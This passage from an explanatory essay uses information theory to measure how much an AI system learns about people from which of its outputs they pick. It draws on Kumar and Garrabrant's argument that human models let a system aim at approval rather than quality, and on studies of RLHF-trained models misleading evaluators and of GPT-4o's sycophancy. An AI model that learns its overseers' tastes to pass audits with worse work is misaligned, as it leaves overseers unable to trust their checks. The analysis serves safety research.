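# How much an AI system can learn about people's goals from the options they pick

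## Why a choice between outputs tells an AI system about people

When an AI system shows someone several outputs and that person picks one, the system gets evidence about what the person wants. Recommendation engines, coding assistants and chatbots all collect such evidence, and their makers usually want as much of it as they can get. But some AI safety researchers would like certain systems to solve hard technical problems while holding little or no information about human beings. Each choice between such a system's outputs gives it a little information about the person choosing. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, provides a way to measure how much.

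Suppose an AI system, the solver, only designs transit networks. Its engineers gave it street maps, soil surveys, construction costs and travel times, but nothing about what councils or commuters like. It offers eight layouts for a new city, and a panel of planners and residents, the chooser, picks layout five, which happens to have the tidiest map. Although nobody entered a preference or labelled any data, the solver now has a record of something new about people, which is that this panel chose layout five over the other seven.

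### The case for systems without human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) gives the fullest case for caution about advanced AI designs that rely on human models, meaning representations inside a system of what people want, approve of or would do. It was written by Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

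Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish two things that "what people want" can mean. Actual preferences are what people want upon reflection, and people may not have full access to them. Procedures for evaluating preferences are stand-ins, such as approval, a rating, or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. The transit panel wants a network that will get people to work reliably for decades at a price the city can afford, but it has only an afternoon to look at eight maps and some supporting figures. Kumar and Garrabrant place human models in the second category, because a system can observe approval and learn to predict it.

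The transit example is also theirs. Engineers who are not quite sure their system is safe test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs it produces look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. On this view, whether the engineers should now trust the system with the real city depends on whether it contains a human model. A system that knows only about transit can aim at the engineers' approval only by designing good transit, but one that also knows what engineers approve of can aim at approval directly. If a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good design, the engineers should expect to get the bad one.

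A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half of the layouts that a solver might submit are good, and auditors approve nine in ten of the good ones. If the solver knows only about transit, its bad layouts aren't designed to look good, and the auditors approve perhaps two in ten of them. An approved layout is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If the solver knows the auditors' tastes and eight in ten of its bad layouts pass, the probability drops to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. That is barely above the 50% chance that a layout was good before the audit, even though the auditors were equally careful in both cases.

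In an independent audit, people check outputs against a standard that the solver has not learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to an exam, where a score reflects knowledge of the material fairly well if the student studied the material, but less well if they studied past papers. They concede that leaving out human models does not make an audit perfectly independent, because engineers who reject a flawed design and rebuild the system also push it, more weakly, towards whatever passes the audit.

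Kumar and Garrabrant's other reasons for avoiding human modelling concern what happens when something goes wrong. If a programming error flips the sign of a system's objective, the result seems less dangerous when the system was built around abstract puzzles than when it was built around an encoding of human values. A good psychological model of people would help a misbehaving system predict which mistakes its overseers will make. Storing human values in a powerful system also gives outsiders something to threaten. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant do not call any of these reasons decisive, and they grant that a system without knowledge of people is harder to put to good use. But they think designers should decide early whether to model humans, and then either do it very well or not do it at all.

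### How far approval and quality come apart

The audit argument depends on there being a difference between what people approve of and what is good. If the two always matched, a solver that learned to please the panel would also have learned to build good networks.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy with user approval by giving one language model four different sets of instructions. On a truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, the version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9%, the version with no special instructions scored 59.6%, and one of two sycophantic versions, told to agree and validate, scored 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the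 other three, but there was no significant difference in ratings between the plain version and the two sycophantic ones. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either. Approval is therefore different from accuracy, but it does not consistently fall as accuracy rises.

It is harder to show that a system trained on approval will exploit the gap. Wen, Zhong and colleagues seemed to show this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards outputs that score highly with a reward model, a stand-in for human judgment. After this training, human evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while correctness barely changed. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that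 the code cut the reading-comprehension stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

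The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. It still fits a narrower version of the audit argument, that a system will learn what sounds right if it can learn that but can't learn what is right.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users and got good results, measured partly by the same kind of clicks. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed several changes acting together and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Still, the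 company had trained and tested the model partly on similar feedback, and the problem was noticed by expert testers who judged the model in a different way.

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on increasing shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same source. They interpreted the gain as overfitting to the Arena rather than general improvement. The result calls for caution because many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and because Arena data includes visitors' prompts, so the votes alone may not explain the gain.

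### How picks bring a human model in

All of these systems learned from human text or human ratings by design. The transit solver's makers didn't want it to learn from either, but it can still learn about people from the panel's picks.

Each pick carries information about how the panel evaluates layouts, and an independent audit depends on the solver not having that information. Suppose the same panel chooses layouts for ten cities, and tidy maps keep winning. If the solver keeps a record of the picks and uses it when composing new layouts, it can predict that tidy maps will win. If anything in its design also favours having its layouts chosen, it will produce tidier maps whether or not the trains run better. The panel's approval is then weaker evidence that a layout is good, as in the drop from 82% to 53%. A record that never influences another output does no damage to the audit, though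 it may do so later if someone connects it to the solver by mistake.

The code editor company Cursor trains its Tab model on this kind of response. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion or carries on typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is p − 0.25. The model therefore earns the most by showing a suggestion exactly when p exceeds 25%, which requires some estimate of p. The engineers did not build in a predictor of acceptance, but write that the model "presumably" learns one internally during training.

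The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28% in relative terms. This is indirect evidence that it learned a model of what users accept, since nobody reports having looked inside for one. Tab is also an imperfect match for the transit solver, because it already knew something about programmers. Still, yes-or-no feedback was enough given sufficient volume, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, 2026) describes a similar loop for Cursor's coding agent, with a new round of training on user responses about every five hours.

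The transit panel will make perhaps a few dozen picks. Whether that is a lot depends on how much each pick reveals, and we need a unit to measure that.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Suppose the panel's goals consist of ten yes-or-no preferences, such as whether it prefers short walks to fast trains and whether it will accept elevated track. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible goal profiles, and the solver initially treats them as equally likely.

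A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer that halves the list of profiles, from 1,024 to 512, supplies one bit. Ten such answers leave a single profile, so the solver began with 10 bits of uncertainty.

Entropy extends this count to cases where the profiles are not equally likely. Write G for the goal and p(g) for the probability that the solver gives to profile g. The entropy is

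H(G) = −Σ p(g) log2 p(g),

where the sum runs over all the profiles. With 1,024 equal probabilities this comes to log2 1,024 = 10 bits, as it should. If the solver already gives one profile a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023, the entropy is only about 6 bits. The panel is the same in both cases. Entropy measures the solver's uncertainty about the panel, so it depends on what the solver believed beforehand.

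Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty. If C is the panel's answer,

I(G;C) = H(G) − H(G|C),

where H(G|C) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the solver has seen the answer. For the question that halves the list, 10 − 9 = 1 bit. A lopsided question does worse. Say that 128 profiles would lead the panel to answer yes and 896 would lead it to answer no. A yes, which comes one time in eight, leaves 7 bits. A no leaves about 9.81. The average remainder is about 9.46 bits, so the question is worth roughly 0.54 bits before anyone answers it. And if the panel answers by tossing a coin, the mutual information is zero.

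Kumar and Garrabrant use the same quantity to state their concern about audits, which is that when a system has a human model, the mutual information between its outputs and human judgment goes up. But a solver that designs excellent networks will also produce outputs that agree with a competent panel's judgment, and that dependence is welcome. Dependence is harmful when it comes from something other than the quality of the design, such as the tidy maps.

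In the transit case, G is the panel's goal, the menu M is the set of eight layouts offered, and the pick C is the panel's response to M, which may be to reject all eight if the rules allow it. The transcript is the full record of menus and picks that the solver has seen.

Three quantities determine how much the transcript can reveal about G. The first is the menu size, k. A pick from k options carries at most log2 k bits on average, which is 3 bits for eight layouts. The second is the number of picks, since what the solver learned from the first city is still in the record when it composes layouts for the tenth. The third is choice noise, the randomness that remains in the pick once the goal and the menu are fixed. Two panels with the same goal may pick different layouts because they met at different times of day, and the more often this happens, the less a single pick reveals about either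 panel's goal.

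## Why one pick carries at most log2 k bits on average

When the transit panel picks from a menu of eight layouts, the solver receives one of eight possible signals, however complicated the panel's wishes are. Three yes-or-no answers also allow 2^3 = 8 combinations, so one pick from eight carries at most log2 8 = 3 bits on average.

### Where the logarithm comes from

This counting argument is twenty years older than Shannon's theory. Hartley (1928), in *Transmission of Information*, wanted a common measure for telegraphs, telephones and picture transmission. He considered an operator who can set a telegraph key to any of three positions. Two settings in a row allow 3^2 = 9 sequences, and n settings allow 3^n. This count is an awkward measure because it grows exponentially with n, while a second ten-word message is no harder to send than the first. Hartley therefore used its logarithm, so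 that n selections carry n times as much information as one, and a single selection among s symbols carries log s. In the Baudot printing telegraph, each character consists of five two-way selections, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible characters and each carries 5 bits in modern units.

Hartley deliberately left meaning out of his measure. He granted that a single "yes" or "no" at the end of a long discussion can matter enormously, but the measure gives it the same value as any other two-way selection. He cared about whether the receiver can tell the symbols apart. On a long enough submarine cable, for example, the receiver can't, because the traces of different key positions blur together.

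Hartley's measure doesn't depend on how likely each symbol is. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon introduced a measure that does, called entropy. He showed that a selection among n options has an entropy of log2 n bits when all n are equally likely and less otherwise, so Hartley's measure is an upper limit. In one of his examples, a source emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 if all four letters were equally likely.

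### The derivation

As before, G is the panel's goal, M is the menu, which now has k outputs, and C is the pick. Every probability below is conditional on the solver's transcript, so the notation omits it.

Once the menu is known, the mutual information between goal and pick is

I(G;C|M) = H(G|M) − H(G|C,M).

This form is hard to work with, because a goal can be almost anything. It helps to turn it round. The uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about one of them plus whatever uncertainty about the other remains once the first is known. Applying this to the goal and the pick, in either order, gives

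H(G|M) + H(C|G,M) = H(C|M) + H(G|C,M),

and moving one term to each side gives

I(G;C|M) = H(C|M) − H(C|G,M).

So the solver learns exactly as much about the goal from the pick as it would learn about the pick from the goal. This helps because the pick, unlike the goal, has only k possible values. Shannon described the same expression for a telegraph line as "the amount received less the part of this which is due to noise". Here the amount received is H(C|M), the solver's uncertainty about which layout the panel will pick. The part due to noise is H(C|G,M), the uncertainty that would remain if the solver knew the goal.

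Entropy is an average of terms log2(1/p), and no probability exceeds 1, so H(C|G,M) can't be negative. Leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger:

I(G;C|M) ≤ H(C|M).

It remains to limit H(C|M). For a given menu, let p1, …, pk be the solver's probabilities for the k possible picks. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Therefore

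Σ pi log2(1/pi) ≤ log2 Σ pi (1/pi) = log2 k.

This is true of every menu of size k, so it is also true on average over menus. The full chain is

I(G;C|M) = H(C|M) − H(C|G,M) ≤ H(C|M) ≤ log2 k.

The derivation assumes nothing about how people choose, so it holds even if the panel is careless, inconsistent or dishonest. It also holds if G stands for everything there is to know about the panel, including its politics, its eyesight and how it reads a map, rather than just its goal. One pick still carries at most 3 bits on average about all of those facts combined. I think this broader version is more useful for anyone trying to keep human models out of a solver, because a solver that has learned how panellists read maps can undermine an independent audit, whether or not map-reading habits count as part of a goal.

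### Holding the menu and the transcript fixed

The simpler quantity I(G;C), which ignores the menu, can badly understate what the solver learns. Suppose the solver offers two layouts, one tidy and one sprawling, and tosses a coin to decide which to list first. The panel's goal determines which layout the panel picks, and the solver considers the two layouts equally likely to be picked. Someone who hears only "the first one" learns nothing about the panel's goal, so I(G;C) = 0. But the solver knows which layout it listed first, so it learns one bit.

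The calculation has to include the transcript because the solver's beliefs change as the picks come in. By the tenth city, the solver may be nearly sure that a tidy map will win. Starting from its original beliefs would wrongly attribute to the tenth pick what the solver learned from the first nine.

Earlier picks also shape later menus, so an outsider who saw that the tenth menu contained only tidy maps could infer something about the panel from the menu alone. Because the solver composed that menu from its own records, it gets new information only from the pick.

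This last step fails if somebody who knows the panel helps write the menu. Suppose the solver submits twenty layouts and its engineers remove the twelve they expect the panel to hate. If the solver sees which eight remain, it has learned something about the panel before the panel has met, and the limit of log2 8 bits on the panel's pick doesn't include that information.

### The chosen output and its number

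The solver learns as much from the number of the chosen transit layout as from getting the whole layout back, even though the layout may fill hundreds of pages and the number is a single digit. The solver wrote all eight layouts, so when it gets the answer "layout five," it can look up the fifth.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Probe with Participation Trophies* for the case where the options are trained AI models. They trained language models with random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were correct. Some of the models improved anyway. But a researcher who repeats such training several times and keeps the run with the best test score has used the correct answers to choose that run.

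To limit how much information enters that way, Mao and colleagues treat the verifier V, the rule that marks answers right or wrong, as the unknown quantity. Let K be the number of the run that the researcher selects from N candidates. Their "selection bits" lemma is

I(V; selected run | all runs) ≤ I(V; K | all runs) ≤ H(K | all runs) ≤ log2 N.

The selected run depends only on the list of runs and the number K, so it can't carry more information than K does. It can carry less if, for example, runs three and six are identical, because K then distinguishes between two copies of the same model. The rest of the derivation is the same as above, with the verifier replacing the goal and the runs replacing the layouts. With eight runs, the choice adds at most 3 bits, even though each candidate in the main experiments is a model with about seven billion parameters.

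The lemma takes the collection of runs as given. To get a limit without that condition, Mao and colleagues need the runs themselves to carry no information about the verifier, just as the transit calculation needs a menu that nobody who knows about the panel has edited. They also exclude cases where a researcher publishes every run's full score, which reveals more than the winner's number, or has already used correct answers to decide how to train, which may also reveal more. The lemma limits only the information in the choice, not how much better the chosen run is than the others.

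### When a pick reaches the cap

The two inequalities in the derivation become equalities under different conditions. H(C|G,M) is zero when a solver that knew the goal could predict the pick with certainty. H(C|M) equals log2 k when the solver considers the panel equally likely to take each option. A pick carries the full log2 k bits only if both conditions hold.

If each of the eight layouts is the favourite under exactly 128 of the 1,024 equally likely goal profiles, 128 profiles remain whatever the panel picks. The solver's uncertainty falls from 10 bits to 7, so the pick provides the maximum of 3 bits. Reaching that maximum also requires the solver to have at least 3 bits of uncertainty before the pick. If earlier picks had already narrowed the list to four equally likely profiles, a menu of eight could reveal no more than the remaining 2 bits.

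Market researchers have long wanted each pick to carry as close to the cap as possible, because people tire of answering questions. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, worked out which menus give a questioner the most information. In their model, each user has a hidden weight for every feature of a product and prefers the option with the highest weighted total. A menu of k options divides the possible weights into k regions, one for each option that could be the favourite. If users always pick their favourite, the expected information in a pick is the entropy of the regions' probabilities. This entropy reaches the cap of log2 k when the regions are equally probable.

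Choice noise lowers that figure, and with some kinds of noise an evenly balanced menu is no longer the most informative. Pallone and colleagues also point out that a questioner with a fixed catalogue may be unable to find options that split the possibilities in the ideal proportions. Small deviations from those proportions lose little information, because the loss grows with the square of the deviation.

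A solver that only tries to design good transit has no reason to balance its menus. Say it expects one layout to win half the time and the other seven to share the remaining half equally. The entropy of the pick is then

½ log2 2 + 7 × (1/14) log2 14 ≈ 0.50 + 1.90 = 2.40 bits,

so the pick carries at most 2.40 bits, compared with a cap of 3.

The shortfall can be much larger when the solver offers a single output and people either accept or reject it. There are two possible responses, so the cap is 1 bit. But if the solver expects people to accept the output 95% of the time, the entropy of their answer is only

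0.95 log2(1/0.95) + 0.05 log2(1/0.05) ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits.

The answer therefore carries at most 0.29 bits on average, although a rare rejection can reveal far more. The limit would be 0.72 bits at an acceptance rate of 80% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A suggestion with a 25% chance of being accepted, the threshold for Cursor's Tab model, yields up to 0.81 bits on average.

These percentages are the solver's expectations, which may differ from the long-run acceptance rate. A solver with no idea whether people will accept its first output may expect up to a full bit from the answer. The average limit is lower than a long-run rate of 95% implies if the solver can predict which outputs people are more likely to accept. For example, if it knows which half of its outputs people always accept and which half they accept 90% of the time, the overall rate is still 95%, but the average limit drops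 from 0.29 bits to 0.23.

### Counting responses instead of items

So far k has been both the number of layouts on the menu and the number of possible responses. In the derivation, k is only the number of values that C can take, which is the number of responses. If the panel may do anything other than pick exactly one layout, the two numbers differ, and using the number of layouts gives the wrong cap, sometimes by a wide margin.

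| What the panel does with eight layouts | Possible responses | Cap on average information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts or rejects the whole batch | 2 | log2 2 = 1 bit |
| Picks one | 8 | log2 8 = 3 bits |
| Picks one, or "none of these" | 8 + 1 = 9 | log2 9 ≈ 3.17 bits |
| Picks the best and the worst | 8 × 7 = 56 | log2 56 ≈ 5.81 bits |
| Ticks any number of layouts, including none | 2^8 = 256 | log2 256 = 8 bits |
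| Ranks all eight without ties | 8! = 40,320 | log2 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits |
| Scores each layout from 1 to 5 | 5^8 = 390,625 | log2 390,625 ≈ 18.6 bits |

Adding "none of these" raises the cap by only 0.17 bits, and it may reduce how much the solver should expect to learn. If the solver thinks the panel has a 50% chance of rejecting every layout and is otherwise equally likely to pick any of them, the entropy of the response is 1 bit for whether the panel rejects the menu, plus half of 3 bits for which layout it picks, or 2.5 bits in total. An evenly balanced menu with no reject option would give 3 bits. The solver can expect the full 3.17 bits only if it thinks the chance of rejection is one in nine, the same as for each layout.

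Ticking acceptable layouts amounts to eight separate yes-or-no answers, so the cap is 8 bits. A ranking is equivalent to a series of picks from a shrinking menu. The panel picks the best of eight, then the best of the remaining seven, and so on down to the last two:

3 + 2.81 + 2.58 + 2.32 + 2 + 1.58 + 1 ≈ 15.3 bits.

Each layout gets one of five marks, so a mark carries at most log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and eight marks carry at most 18.6 bits. Hartley measured pictures the same way, multiplying the number of small squares in the picture by the logarithm of the number of shades a viewer can distinguish. A score sheet has a higher cap than a full ranking but can't reproduce one, because with eight layouts and five marks some layouts have to tie. Its extra capacity comes from recording how good each layout is, which a ranking leaves out.

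By this count, one sheet of scores can carry as much information as six single picks from a menu of eight. In practice the gap is probably smaller. If the solver knows that the panel gives every layout a 3 or a 4, only 2^8 score sheets are possible and the limit falls to 8 bits. Pallone and colleagues say that picking a favourite measures preference more robustly than rating or ranking does, which suggests that more of the information in a ranking or a score sheet is noise. That is a reason to expect less than 18.6 bits, but anyone who needs a guaranteed upper limit still has to use the full count.

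The same arithmetic gives a minimum number of questions an AI system must ask to learn people's preferences. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the case k = 2, in which one comparison between two outputs reveals at most 1 bit. A ranking of eight layouts can hold 15.3 bits, so guaranteeing its recovery takes at least 16 two-way comparisons. The paper puts the number of comparisons for K outputs on the order of K² log K if the pairs are random, and on the order of K log K if each question takes account of the earlier answers. Random pairs waste questions on results that earlier answers already suggest. For example, once the panel has preferred layout A to B and B to C, a solver that assumes consistent preferences can predict that the panel will prefer A to C, so asking about that pair yields almost nothing.

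The number of possible responses also limits leakage under a stricter measure, which is based on how much an observation helps someone guess a secret. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) prove that, by this measure, an observation with n possible values can't leak more than log2 n bits about anything, so one with two possible values can't leak more than one bit. Someone who knows nothing about the solver's beliefs can therefore still find an upper limit on the leakage by counting the possible responses.

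The count must include every response the solver could receive. If the panel can miss the deadline and the solver's log records that, silence is a ninth response, even if the form has no "none of these" button. A comment box or a record of how long the panel took adds many more. The count falls if the panel ranks all eight layouts but the engineers pass on only the winner. The solver then receives one of eight possible messages, so the cap is again 3 bits.

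## How noise in human choice lowers the cap

The derivation of the log2 k cap left out the noise term, H(C|G,M). Restoring this term lowers the cap by its value in bits.

### A panel that sometimes misses its favourite

Suppose the panel takes its favourite layout with probability 1 − e, and otherwise picks evenly among the other k − 1. A solver that knew the favourite would still be unsure whether the panel missed it. That uncertainty is worth

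H(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

bits. When the panel does miss, which happens a fraction e of the time, the solver is also unsure which of the other k − 1 layouts it took. Adding the two gives

H(C|G,M) = H(e) + e log2(k − 1),

and since H(C|M) is at most log2 k, a pick carries at most

log2 k − H(e) − e log2(k − 1)

bits on average. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel. A pick reaches it when the solver considers every layout equally likely to be the favourite.

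| Chance of missing the favourite | 2 layouts | 4 layouts | 8 layouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.63 | 2.57 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.49 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

An error rate of 25% removes about four fifths of the information in a choice between two layouts, but only half of the information in a choice among eight. The loss is greater with two layouts because picking the favourite 75% of the time is a smaller improvement over chance, since a random pick would be right 50% of the time with two layouts and 12.5% of the time with eight.

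Errors lower the capacity only to the extent that they are unpredictable. If a panel always chose the worse of two layouts, e would be 1, but the formula would still give a full bit, because a solver that knew this could reverse every answer. The capacity reaches zero at e = 1 − 1/k, where the panel picks at random.

### The logit model

It is unrealistic to give the panel the same error rate on every menu. People rarely choose a terrible layout over an excellent one, but they often go either way between two that they like about equally. The logit model, also called the Boltzmann model, builds this in. If u_i is the utility of layout i, meaning how much the panel values it, then the chance that the panel picks layout i is

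P(i) = exp(βu_i) / Σ exp(βu_j),

where the sum runs over the whole menu. The parameter β controls how closely the picks follow the utilities. At β = 0 the panel picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best layout. Utility has no natural unit, so a value of β means nothing until someone fixes the scale: doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With β = 1, a layout worth 1 more than its only rival wins about 73% of the time, and a layout worth 3 more wins about 95%.

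For two options, this is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which most RLHF systems use to turn human comparisons into a reward model. Its probabilities depend only on differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of its statistics. If the panel valued every layout 10 points more, the probability of each pick would stay the same, so no number of comparisons could reveal the change.

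Under the logit model, a bigger menu can carry less information. Suppose β = 1 and one layout is worth 1.1 more than each of the others, which tie. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, the favourite is three times as likely to be picked as any single other layout. It is therefore picked 75% of the time from a menu of two, 50% from a menu of four and 30% from a menu of eight. If the solver considers each layout equally likely to be the favourite, the pick carries 0.19, 0.21 and 0.15 bits respectively. The cap triples between two layouts and eight, but the information falls because the seven other layouts together draw most of the picks.

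### How often people give the same answer twice

The most direct way to estimate e is to show people the same menu again. Few preference datasets do this. In one that does, from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to stored personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 judgments without seeing their earlier ones. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

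If each person has a fixed favourite but picks the other option with probability e, independently each time, the two picks match with probability (1 − e)² + e². A match rate of 68% then implies e = 0.20, which limits one comparison to 0.28 bits. This conversion is rough because some of the mismatches may have been answers of "about the same", which the form allowed, and because a person who makes the same mistake twice looks consistent. Still, it suggests that such a comparison carries well under half of its 1-bit cap.

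Participants who had first called one answer much better chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it slightly better. The logit model predicts a gap in this direction, but with only 75 comparisons, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

In *DRACULA* (2026), eighteen people chose which actions an AI research assistant should take on their own questions, such as adding a table or starting with definitions, and chose again from the same actions five months later. Their new choices predicted the old ones with an average macro-F1 score of 0.672, where random guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Individual scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. GPT-5, given each person's other past selections, predicted the original choices about as well as the person's later choices did, scoring 0.664.

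Not all of that instability is noise. One participant dropped an action after becoming "interested in solutions, not new insights", so both picks may have accurately reported what that person wanted at the time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that participants often revised their ratings of AI answers after acting on them. Whether the first rating counts as noisy depends on what G stands for, because that rating may be a poor guide to what people want on reflection but a good guide to what they approve of at first sight.

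Some judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and no rating moved by more than one point when they saw the same pair again in reverse order. However, they were rating similarity, not which response they wanted.

### Disagreement between people

Much more data exists on whether different people agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators choosing from four labels all gave the same one in 39.18% of cases, compared with the 6.25% expected from random guessing. Many disagreements in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) involved ties. Two people gave the same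 verdict only 44.0% of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts just 10.0% of the time.

Putting these rates into the capacity formula as choice noise would be a mistake, because two experts who disagree may each be consistent but want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but does not reach the system that learns from it, such as who answered, on what day, or by which criterion. To a system that doesn't know who answered, differences in taste look like random error. Recording who gave each answer turns part of that apparent noise into information about individuals.

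Hidden context can also push answers in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which people scored AI responses or prompts from 0 to 100. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, presumably because people don't have settled opinions about greetings. Another scored a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the raters also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Random error around a common opinion wouldn't produce that difference, although a correlation across people can't show that inconsistency causes leniency.

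*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that a rater's errors may shift with the rater's state, especially under stress or after long exposure to disturbing material. In its model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, which changes their chance of preferring one response by δ. The average preference then moves by f × δ. If 20% of labels come from raters in that state and their preference shifts by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make correlated errors. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the sample gives only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

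All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

If error depends on state, a limit on leakage based on the average error rate can be too low. Suppose the panel chooses between two layouts and fails to pick its favourite 5% of the time when fresh and 45% of the time when tired, and is in each state half the time. Its average error rate is 25%, for which the formula gives 0.19 bits. But if the log records the time of each meeting and the solver can use it to tell which state the panel was in, each fresh pick carries 0.71 bits and each tired pick carries 0.01. The average is 0.36 bits, almost twice as much, even though the panel's choices are the same.

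### When noise reveals more

So far noise has only reduced what the solver learns, which may suggest that human inconsistency is an automatic protection. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested the closely related assumption that a robot watching someone act learns more about that person's goal if the person is perfectly rational.

The experiment used simulated people, since nobody can assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true goal. The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions available in each. A goal consisted of three rewards that could each take four values, which gave 4^3 = 64 possible goals. Each person followed either the best possible plan or a plan distorted by one of eight biases, which included logit noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control.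 The robot was given the exact type and strength of the person's bias. After watching up to 30 steps, it used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of every goal.

For seven of the eight biases, there was at least one strength at which the biased person revealed more about their goal than the rational one. The exception was a distortion based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses and gains unequally. This comparison uses the most revealing strength of each bias, and many other settings, particularly extreme ones, made the goal harder to infer. The experiment therefore shows that departures from rationality can make a goal easier to infer, but not that a typical biased person is easier to read than a rational one.

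A simulated driving task shows why. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and speed matters to the driver at one of four levels. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the level. One who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. Chan and colleagues' results, converted to bits, show that the far-sighted driver's behaviour revealed less than 0.01 bits about the goal, while the short-sighted driver's revealed about 1 bit out of a possible 2.

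These gains depend on having the right model of the bias. If the robot assumed logit noise but the person had some other bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its original beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a large one further off. A robot that assumes logit noise concludes that they don't value the large reward much more than the small one. A robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed logit noise.

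The transit solver can spoil the audit even with a wrong model of human choice, because it only needs to predict which maps the panel will pick. For example, it might infer that the panel values tidiness for its own sake, when in fact the panel is rushed and tidy maps are quicker to read. It would be wrong about the panel's goal but would still correctly predict that tidy maps win.

### Why this is consistent with the cap

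Noise can add information, as a choice between two layouts shows. Suppose the solver knows that the panel prefers layout A to layout B, but not by how much. A is worth 0.1 more than B under one goal and 3 more under the other, and the solver considers the two goals equally likely.

A perfect chooser picks A under both goals, so the pick reveals 0 bits about which one holds. A logit chooser with β = 1 picks A about 52.5% of the time under the first goal and 95.3% of the time under the second. Averaged over the two goals, the chance of A is 73.9%, so

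H(C|M) ≈ 0.83 bits,

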